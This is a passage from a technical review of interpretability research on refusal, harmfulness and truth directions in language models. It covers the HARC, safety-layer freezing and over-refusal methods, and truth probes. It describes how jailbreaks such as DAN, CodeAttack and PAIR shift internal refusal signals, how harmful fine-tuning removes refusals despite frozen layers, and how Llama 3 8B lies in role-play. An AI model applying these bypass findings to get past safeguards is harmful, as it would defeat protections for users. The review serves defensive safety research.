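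Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, shows a different profile. The prompt-side cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, rising modestly over layers 13 to 19 and more sharply at the end. In the reply, harmfulness and refusal become more alike with depth, as their cosine rises from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27. In Llama, it falls from 0.45 to 0.27.

Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that in all five families harmfulness and refusal separate in the reply, and that each concept's prompt and reply directions align. Separation on the prompt side was cleanest in Llama and Gemma, and weakest in Mistral and Qwen. This is a partial replication, and part of it follows from the choice of layer. Writing $h$ and $r$ for the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and $h'$ and $r'$ for those in the reply,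 they compared each model at a layer with a high value of

$$(1-|\cos(h,r)|)\,(1-|\cos(h',r')|)\,|\cos(h,h')|\,|\cos(r,r')|.$$

This score rewards the same properties they then report. The Qwen results are also hard to reconcile, since the detailed analysis shows low similarity in the prompt and high similarity in the reply, while the five-family comparison shows the opposite pattern for Qwen.

Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, had different effects on the harmfulness and refusal scores at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B. DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, left the harmfulness score high but lowered the refusal score. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness score but raised the refusal score. These PAIR prompts therefore succeeded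 even though the refusal direction was active before the reply began, which contradicts the paper's general statement that successful attacks suppress it. Once the model was writing its reply, the harmfulness score was high for DAN and PAIR and moderate for CodeAttack.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

If some jailbreaks lower only one of the two scores, a model might resist them better when either score is enough to trigger a refusal. Chua and colleagues built a fine-tuning method, also called HARC, on this idea. It trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On a harmful prompt, with $p_h$ and $p_r$ the cosines between the hidden states and the two directions, the loss at each trained layer is

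$$L = \max(0,\, 0.5-p_h) + \max(0,\, 0.5-p_r).$$

If $p_h$ is 0.6 and $p_r$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.4 and acts only to raise the refusal score. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises positive scores. The same terms apply to the reply, and two more terms train the model to write refusals and keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. The method recomputes the directions every 200 steps and trains the layers with the highest separation scores (layers 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen 2.5 7B).

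A GPT-4o judge rated replies to four jailbreak methods for harmfulness. The table gives the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of harmless prompts refused on two benchmarks, before and after training:

| Model | Jailbreak harmfulness | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
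| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

HARC barely changed the smaller models' average scores on general ability tests. A rival method, RepBend, lowered the attack score for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.078 but made the model refuse 88% of the harmless XSTest prompts. HARC did make the two large models more likely to refuse harmless prompts, however, and it lowered the CodeAttack score for Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.350 to 0.290. The training can only amplify an existing harm signal, and CodeAttack prompts produce very little of one. An attacker who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

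The loss terms that act on the two directions help. On three of the attacks, training without them left Llama 3.1 8B at 0.233 and Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.400, compared with 0.120 and 0.173 for the full method. Applying them only to the prompt or only to the reply worked about as well on average. But Chua and colleagues didn't vary the trained layers, so the results don't show that layers 25 to 28 are a better target than layer 12.

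### What feeds the refusal direction

Lee and colleagues looked for the causes of the refusal signal at an earlier layer. They used Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer chat model, and took its refusal direction from layer 15 at the last template token. Let $R$ be the hidden state's score along that direction. They computed the gradient of $R$ with respect to the hidden states at layer 5, which is the small change there that would raise the refusal score fastest. They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder, each with its own direction $d_i$, by

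$$d_i \cdot \nabla R,$$

summed over the prompt's tokens. Finally, they added the top features at layer 5, on the prompt tokens only, to see whether the model would refuse.

The model normally answers "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". For this prompt, the feature that pushed most strongly toward refusal concerned sexual content, followed by sexual violence and domination. Features that pushed against refusal concerned social gestures and farewells. Adding the sexual-content feature made the model respond to the prompt by refusing to generate sexually explicit material. An infectious-disease feature made it refuse a question about a laboratory experiment and mention a "potentially dangerous pathogen". A scam feature made it respond to a question about getting paid by a client by refusing to help with scams.

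The wording of these refusals is fairly weak evidence because, as a reader of the post objected, models often refuse first and invent reasons afterwards. In a more direct measurement, adding the top features at layer 5 substantially raised the refusal score at layer 15, while adding randomly chosen features had a smaller effect.

Lee and colleagues tested three hand-written prompts, which they call "very cherry-picked", and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They expect the method to give interpretable features only for prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance. The experiment shows that such features can drive the refusal direction, but not how often they do.

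### Harm or just the topic

The layer 5 features are closer to topics than to judgments about a request. A topic detector can look like recognition of harm, because most harmful test prompts mention bombs, drugs or hacking and most harmless ones do not. It would also work at very shallow layers, because after a layer or two attention has already carried parts of the earlier words' vectors to the last token, where a linear probe can do roughly what a word-counting classifier does.

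Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that simple classifiers based on words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on standard datasets, not far behind probes on hidden states. Even probes on the first layer scored above 94%, but their accuracy fell sharply on new data. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of test prompts while keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B then correctly classified only 21% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to 96% when they also changed the phrasing, because the probe had learned how harmful requests in the dataset tend to be worded. Probes also gave false alarms on 40 to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

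These results are also relevant to the directions in this section, since a difference in means between two datasets includes every systematic difference between them. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, which they take as a sign of robust understanding. The earlier results suggest that the signal may instead track only topic words, since such a signal would survive the retraining equally well.

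Mishra and colleagues compared the instruction-token signal with classifiers that use only the text. They tested prompts reworded to disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones sound alarming. The method Zhao and colleagues had proposed, trained on 2,000 examples per class, ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 65% of the time. A word-based classifier trained on the same data managed 75%. A linear probe reached 81%, close to the 79% of a classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings. The probe's one clear advantage was on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where it beat the embedding classifier in all 15 models. The hidden states at that token therefore probably contain information beyond the wording, but extracting it takes a lot of labelled data.

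Some evidence suggests that the signal becomes less superficial with depth. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad fits a harm direction at each layer and reports that scores along it rise steadily with depth for harmful prompts but stay flat or fluctuate for benign ones. Mohammad interprets this as surface form appearing in early layers and intent in later ones. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, harmfulness was most readable at layer 15 of OLMo 3 7B, close to the midpoint. Neither result rules out a topic detector that improves with context. Ruling this out would require plotting accuracy by layer on pairs such as the bomb and the bread, with wording held constant.

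### Testing the sequence

The claims about detection, decision and expression rest on different kinds of evidence. Zhao and colleagues' steering test provides causal evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, but little evidence about which comes first when the model runs without steering. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is the best evidence for a link from detection to decision, because it is the only one that changes an earlier layer and measures the refusal direction at a later one. It covers only three prompts in one small model.

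Similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions can't establish or rule out a causal link between them. For example, in a hidden state with two entries, $x$ and $y$, a layer could read harmfulness from $x$ and write refusal to $y$. The two directions would be at right angles even though harmfulness completely determined refusal. The falling cosine similarity in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't show that the decision to refuse has become independent of harmfulness, and the peak at layer 12 doesn't show that the decision happens there. The rise in Mishra and colleagues' statistic between relative depths of 0.4 and 0.5 is better evidence of when the decision happens, though it comes from reading the hidden states without changing them.

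Expressing the refusal in text is the least understood step. Adding the refusal direction produces refusals, so later layers respond to it, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that how those layers turn it into text is poorly understood. The PAIR prompts got harmful replies despite a raised refusal score at layer 27, which suggests that a strong refusal signal late in the network is not always enough to make the model refuse.

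## Training edits confined to a band of layers

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas steering changes the hidden states only while it is applied. Developers can also restrict training to chosen layers. Companies often fine-tune a chat model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. If refusal depended on a few adjacent layers, a developer could protect it by freezing those layers during fine-tuning, or correct it by training only those layers.

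### Finding the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for such layers in four chat models. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the last-token hidden states of two prompts, either both harmless or one harmless and one malicious. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs became clearly less alike than the harmless pairs. If the harmless pairs were 30 degrees apart on average and the mixed pairs 45 degrees, for example, the gap would be 15 degrees.

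The gap locates the band only roughly. To find its edges, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a candidate range of layers by a constant above one and checked how often the model refused harmless questions containing alarming words. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, adding another safety-relevant layer to the range should increase false refusals, while adding a layer that has little to do with safety dilutes the effect of the others.

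The last column of this table gives the layer from which Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction, where they tested the same model:

| Model | Safety layers | Relative depth | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6–14 of 32 | 0.19–0.44 | 14 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 of 18 | 0.33–0.61 | 10 |
| Phi-3 mini | 11–15 of 32 | 0.34–0.47 | not tested |

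In all three shared models, the refusal direction comes from the top of the band or one layer below it. This is consistent with the band building up the signal and the direction being easiest to use once the signal is complete. However, three models is a small sample, and the two studies may number their layers slightly differently.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with the safety layers frozen. The models mostly kept refusing, whereas they stopped when every layer was fine-tuned. Performance on the new task was similar with both methods. Li and colleagues also ran the pair comparison on versions of the models from before safety training, and concluded that this training creates the safety layers.

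### Freezing the band against harmful data

A developer who fine-tunes on ordinary data faces a milder problem than one whose customer supplies harmful examples on purpose. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, who are not the team behind the layer 5 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, tested the harder case. They fine-tuned Li and colleagues' four models on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and repeated the training with the published safety layers frozen. As a control, they froze the same number of layers elsewhere. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused in coherent text, as a range over three runs:

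| Model | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma 2B | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3 mini | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the safety layers did not clearly do better than the control. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from the original result to the data. They say the earlier evaluation covered only ordinary instructions and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Baek also lists a harmful-data attack among the original tests, so the two accounts don't quite match.

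The researchers also used activation patching to locate their own band in six models. They ran the original and the damaged model on the same text and replaced the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the original's, both for the prompt and for every token of the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals came back abruptly when they did this at around layer 15. The later layers of the damaged model could therefore still produce a refusal if they received the right hidden state. This suggests that the damage lay in the earlier layers, and that protecting those layers might protect refusal.

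Freezing layers 0 to 17 did not prevent training on 100 harmful examples from cutting the refusal rate from at least 92% to at most 1%. The hidden states up to layer 17 were identical to the original model's, so the training must have changed what later layers did with them. Repeating the patching restored refusals only at layers 27 and 28. The results were similar in the other five models, each frozen up to its own measured depth.

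Freezing made the replies less harmful. Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated fewer replies unsafe for all six models. The unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63% in OLMo 2 13B, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the safer replies were coherent and included a legal or ethical warning, but did not explicitly refuse.

With less harmful data, freezing worked much better. In Llama 3.1 8B, it preserved refusals after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a 100-example training set was harmful, the model still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15% of the set was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14% of those requests. So freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally include a few harmful examples, but an attacker can defeat it by adding more.

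One reason for the failure may be that Li and colleagues located the band by how the model separates harmful from harmless prompts, and that separation survives the attack. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to the same model after the attack, where its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across the six models. The same prompts were almost as separable in three base models without safety training. This is some evidence against the claim that safety training creates the band, but the probe and the cosine comparison measure different things, and safety training may enlarge a difference that was already there.

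By contrast, *Q-realign* (2026) reports that fine-tuning sharply reduces the separation at most layers, particularly with more malicious data. The two findings may be compatible. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning mostly preserved the ranking of prompts but shifted the scores as a whole, and with its original cutoff the probe was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 cases. A monitor calibrated before fine-tuning can therefore fail afterwards, even though the hidden states still contain the information it needs.

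### Penalising drift in a band

Instead of freezing layers, a developer can block only one kind of change to them. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Afterward, the 3B model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. Probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but they could no longer predict from any layer whether the model would refuse. Here too, fine-tuning seems to have damaged the decision to refuse rather than the recognition of harm.

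Zhu and colleagues chose layers by measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the hidden states on harmful prompts and dividing this by the movement on harmless prompts. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the smaller model and layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the larger one. These bands are at a greater relative depth than most of Li and colleagues' safety layers. This is not surprising, because the ratio is highest where fine-tuning does the most safety-specific damage, which need not be where harmful and harmless prompts first separate.

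At each chosen layer $\ell$ they took a safety direction $\hat s_\ell$, the normalised difference in means between conversations ending in refusal and in compliance. They then measured the drift along it,

$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{base}})\cdot \hat s_\ell,$$

and added a penalty on $d_\ell^2$ to the training loss. Changes at right angles to the safety direction cost nothing, so the model can still learn to reason. The penalty restored safety in both models and preserved their scores on reasoning benchmarks. However, the drift sometimes reappeared in layers outside the penalised band, and Zhu and colleagues then had to widen it. This resembles what happened when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers, except that here nobody was trying to get around the defence. The evidence is limited to the two models where the problem appeared. Two 14B Qwen runs, Gemma 3 4B and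 Ministral 3 3B did not meet the researchers' criterion for it.

Other methods select layers after fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* merges a fine-tuned layer with its safety-aligned counterpart only if the layer has moved away from safe behaviour. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) remove the fine-tuning update from layers where it weakens safety. Unlike methods that fix a band in advance, both can respond to damage in any layer.

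### Training a band to reduce false refusals

A developer can also confine training to a band of layers. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) wanted models to refuse fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used LoRA, as HARC does, to train small add-on matrices, which they added only to certain layers.

They chose the layers by a pair comparison much like Li and colleagues'. Let $\rho_{bb}$, $\rho_{hh}$ and $\rho_{bh}$ be the average cosine similarities of two benign prompts, two harmful prompts and one of each. The separation at layer $\ell$ is

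$$g(\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\rho_{bb}(\ell)+\rho_{hh}(\ell)\big)-\rho_{bh}(\ell).$$

They fixed the width of the band at about a third of the network and picked the position where $g$ grew fastest on average. This is the same as picking the window where $g$ rises most from the first layer to the last, because the layer-by-layer increases add up to that rise. In Llama 2 7B, this gave layers 12 to 22, while Li and colleagues' band in the same model was layers 6 to 14. The two methods use nearly the same measurement, but their bands share only three layers, so which layers are labeled "safety layers" depends a good deal on the procedure used to find them.

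The training set had 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 100 alarming but harmless requests, also with helpful answers. Each example yields a gradient, which describes how to change the weights to make its answer more or less likely. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful examples were similar and lay mostly in a few directions. They removed the part of each alarming but harmless example's gradient that lay in those directions. For example, if gradients had two coordinates and those of harmful examples lay along the first, a gradient of (3, 2) would become (0, 2). A second loss term pushed the representations of harmful prompts and alarming but harmless prompts apart at the last layer.

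The choice of band turned out to matter a lot. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that Llama 2 7B answered on five benchmarks after training with this method, except in the first two rows:

| Trained layers | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| 12–22, ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
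| 13 only | 78.7 | 53.4 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 71.2 |
| 1–11 | 82.7 | 61.9 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| 12–22 | 95.1 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 |
| 14–24 | 84.0 | 62.4 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 |
| 23–32 | 80.9 | 56.0 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 74.9 |
| All 32 | 95.6 | 77.0 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 88.9 |

Harmful and falsely refused requests looked most clearly separate at layer 13 in a two-dimensional plot, but training that layer alone gave the worst result on most benchmarks. On two of them, the model did slightly worse than with no training. The comparison is somewhat unfair because one layer has far fewer weights to train than eleven. The plots also leave out most of the hidden state, so a probe may still separate two groups that overlap in a deeper layer's plot.

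Layers 14 to 24 gave the strangest result. That band is as wide as layers 12 to 22 and shares nine layers with it, yet it scored about 11 points lower on XSTest and nearly 15 lower on OR-Bench-Hard. It did about as well as layers 1 to 11, with which it shares no layers. On four of the five benchmarks it also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning of layers 12 to 22, so moving the band by two layers lowered scores more than dropping the new method did.

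Layers 12 and 13 may be unusually important in combination with the layers just after them. The gap in OR-Bench-Hard scores isn't due to a few odd questions, since the benchmark has over a thousand test prompts. But one would expect neighbouring layers to be more interchangeable than this, and the comparison gives only one score per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. The exact boundaries deserve little weight until someone repeats the comparison with several random seeds and moves the band one layer at a time.

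Training all 32 layers worked as well as training the selected eleven. The band's main advantage was that it had about a third as many weights to update. Safety scores barely depended on which layers were trained, and on JailbreakBench they were 96 or 97% for the early, middle, late and full settings.

### Editing every layer

*Turning the Spell Around* does away with the band. In it, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) compute a refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions at one selected layer, much as Arditi and colleagues did. They then build this direction permanently into every matrix that writes to the residual stream, in all layers, without any training. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, replaces each such matrix $W$ with

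$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{\top},$$

where $\hat s$ is the direction at length one, $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $x$, the matrix now writes an extra $\alpha(\bar w\cdot x)\hat s$. The factor $\bar w\cdot x$ is simply the average entry of $Wx$, the update that the matrix would have written anyway. When that average is negative, the edit pushes away from refusal, so nothing in the formula guarantees a push in the right direction for every input.

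In practice, the edit usually made models refuse more harmful requests. Among nine chat models, the largest gain was in Yi 6B, which refused 99.5% of harmful requests, up from 81.3%. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Scores on MMLU changed by at most 0.6 points. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had the largest drop in harmless requests answered, from 98.6% to 91.4%. With this method, the choice of layer matters only for finding the direction.

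Lee and colleagues mention two earlier defences that also targeted harmful representations directly. Representation Noising removes these representations across all layers, and circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, interrupt them as they form.

### Whether safety is stored in the band

A successful edit does not prove that the behaviour was stored in the edited layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) examines this inference for factual knowledge. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that carry a fact, and had then edited weights there to change the fact. Hase and colleagues found that the layer identified by causal tracing was not the best layer to edit. They argue that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edited component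 had to change at all, or whether another component would have been a better choice.

The safety results have the same gaps. Training layers 12 to 22 gave better results than the other bands Chen and colleagues tried, but training layers 1 to 11 also made Llama 2 7B answer more of the harmless requests on every benchmark. HARC made models more resistant to jailbreaks by training much later layers. Training can use any layer that influences the output, because changing early layers alters the input to the middle layers, and changing late layers alters how the model uses the middle layers' output. Success in a band shows that its layers influence refusal, which helps in choosing what to train, but many other layers may influence it too.

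To protect refusal, the frozen layers had to do more than influence it. They had to be enough to maintain it whatever the rest of the network learned, and with 100 harmful examples they were not. In the weight-copying experiments by Zong and colleagues, a few middle layers were also not enough to restore refusal in their Llama pair.

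## True and false statements

Many harmful requests are recognizable from their topic words, but nothing in the wording of "Indium has the symbol As" marks it as false. The model has to recall indium's symbol and compare it with the one in the sentence, so we would expect truth to become readable only after the model has retrieved that fact. Researchers usually test this by giving a model one statement at a time and reading the hidden state at its last token.

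### Five layers in two early models

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took true statements from a table of facts and made false ones by copying in a value from another row. They then trained a small neural network to classify hidden states from one layer at a time in two 32-layer models, OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B. Each classifier learned from five topics and faced the sixth as a test, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. The table gives its average accuracy:

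| Layer | OPT 6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 71.1% |

Accuracy fell towards the end of both models. Azaria and Mitchell had expected this because the last layers mainly prepare the next token. But they tested no layer below 16, so accuracy in Llama 2 7B may peak earlier. Accuracy also varied by topic. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, it was 92% for cities and 69% for chemical elements.

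The hidden states held more information than the model's answers did. When asked directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, OPT was right only about 54% of the time. Randomly shuffling the true and false labels lowered the classifier's accuracy on the training data from 86% to 63%, so it was not simply memorising its examples.

The best layer changed when OPT had written the statements itself. On 245 of these, layer 28 did best, at 71%, and layer 16 did worst, at 65%. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change. These statements were also harder to label. Three human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter.

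### Truth at the full stop

Before they trained any probes, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to find which hidden states matter. They gave Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The correct continuation is "FALSE", or "TRUE" if Toronto replaces Chicago. They patched hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how much each patch moved the log-odds towards "TRUE".

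Copying had a large effect in three places:

- **The city name.** These states probably just tell the model which city the sentence is about.
- **The last token of the prompt, in later layers.** Here the logit lens already shows words such as "true", so these states hold the model's answer.
- **The last word of the statement and its full stop.** Both tokens are the same in the two runs, so any effect here must come from information that attention has brought in from earlier in the sentence.

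Marks and Tegmark interpreted the states at the end of a statement as holding its truth value. In Llama 2 13B, the deepest of these states is at layer 15, a relative depth of 0.38. They found the same pattern in the 7B model. In the 70B model, the pattern appeared for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations, so models don't always store a summary at the full stop.

They then presented statements without the labelled examples and looked at the hidden states over the full stop. Early layers did not separate true statements from false ones. The separation appeared quickly in the early middle layers, and somewhat later for statements that join two claims with "and". From there to the late middle layers, the overall picture changed little from layer to layer.

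Larger models represented truth more generally. Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" with the corresponding "smaller than" statements. In the 7B model, the hidden states clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. In the two larger models, probes trained only on these number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two datasets share no topic, so the probes could not have relied on topic to do this.

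### Why probes fail on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that it failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that merely goes along with truth in the training data. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement on topic $i$ as

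$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and the order is reversed for negated ones.

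True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along $t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements learns the first of these. How well it separates negated statements depends on

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe is useless on negated statements. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe gets them backwards.

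This also helps explain how the effect of negation changes with depth in Llama 2 13B. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false for statements about cities and for their negations are opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles around layer 12, and the same in later layers. In the formula, $t_P$ dominates early and $t_G$ overtakes it around layer 12. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, which holds between Paris and France whether the sentence has "is in" or "is not in". A probe trained on affirmative statements at too early a layer may therefore look accurate while detecting only association.

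For each model, Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. This was layer 12 in Llama 3 8B, layer 14 in Llama 2 13B and layer 16 in Gemma 7B. They found the two directions in all three models, and the published version of their paper adds Mistral 7B.

Their classifier, which uses $t_G$ and corrects for polarity, was 94% accurate on topics it had not seen. An ordinary linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements did equally well, so most of the improvement on simple statements comes from the training data. On statements joined by "and" or "or", the new classifier was 75% accurate and the ordinary probe 70%.

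The difference was larger for lies that Llama 3 8B told in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. The new classifier distinguished clear lies from clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe. This test had only 104 replies, and one of the researchers labelled them. The model also lied in most scenarios that gave it a reason to, so Bürger and colleagues had only six honest replies to check whether the classifier was detecting the lie or the incentive.

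### Likely, familiar or true

True sentences are often more probable, so a truth probe might only track how likely a text is. Negation helps separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigns it is 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

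Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that makes no factual claims, where the last token was either the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the two diverge. Truth probes must therefore pick up something besides probability. Azaria and Mitchell found the same in individual sentences. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter and more familiar. Their classifier gave the first a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

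Even with these controls, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. A probe trained on one topic can also rely on features that indicate truth only within that topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both of their directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities.

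More varied training data should make such shortcuts less useful. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the variety of the data improved transfer more than the amount did. Transfer also depends on the format of the text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to other formats. A probe's high score on single sentences is therefore weak evidence that it would detect lies in a long chat.

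### How a one-layer model comes to encode truth

A language model learns only to predict text, so it is not obvious why it would represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it does so because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. After one false claim, a model can then predict the next claim better by giving more probability to another false one. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict, although such pairs were rare.

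They tested the idea in a very small model. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing whether a text is truthful reduces the average uncertainty about its last token by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

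This is one bit when half the texts are truthful, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model has a single attention layer, followed by layer normalisation, a rescaling step that here divides each vector by its length. After training, it encodes truth as follows:

1. When the layer reads "France", it adds the expected attribute, Paris, to the residual stream and subtracts France.
2. When it reads the attribute "Paris", it adds the matching subject, France, and subtracts Paris.
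3. For "France Paris", these contributions cancel. For "France Rome", the layer has added Paris and Italy and subtracted France and Rome, and nothing cancels. The vector is therefore longer after a false pair.
4. The leftovers differ from one false pair to the next, so no single direction separates true from false yet. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe must fail at this point.
5. Layer normalisation shrinks the longer vectors more. This also shrinks the entries that are the same in every text, such as the one that marks a token's position. If that entry is 1 and the squared length of the vector is 2 for a true pair and 4 for a false one, it becomes 0.71 or 0.5. A linear probe can now read truth from this entry alone.
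6. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in the attribute it remembers for the next subject after a true pair, and less confident after a false one. This is what improves its predictions.

In a version where all the weights could change and 99% of texts were truthful, the model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. Truth became linearly readable quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less likely to give the memorised attribute after a false pair. When every text was truthful, the truth encoding never appeared.

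Some of this carries over to larger models. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer in a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability when two false sentences came before it than when true ones did. Ravfogel and colleagues also tracked Pythia 6.9B during training. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 0.6% to 87.5%, and the AUROC of a truth probe rose from 0.47 to 0.83. But the two rose together for much of that time, without a sharp second phase.

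The researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation between true and false statements in Pythia, where the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. The small model therefore suggests a plausible reason why models learn to encode truth, but large models probably use a different mechanism. Large models may still, like the small one, have to recall a fact before they can compare a claim with it, which would explain why early layers show no separation.

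### Truth neurons

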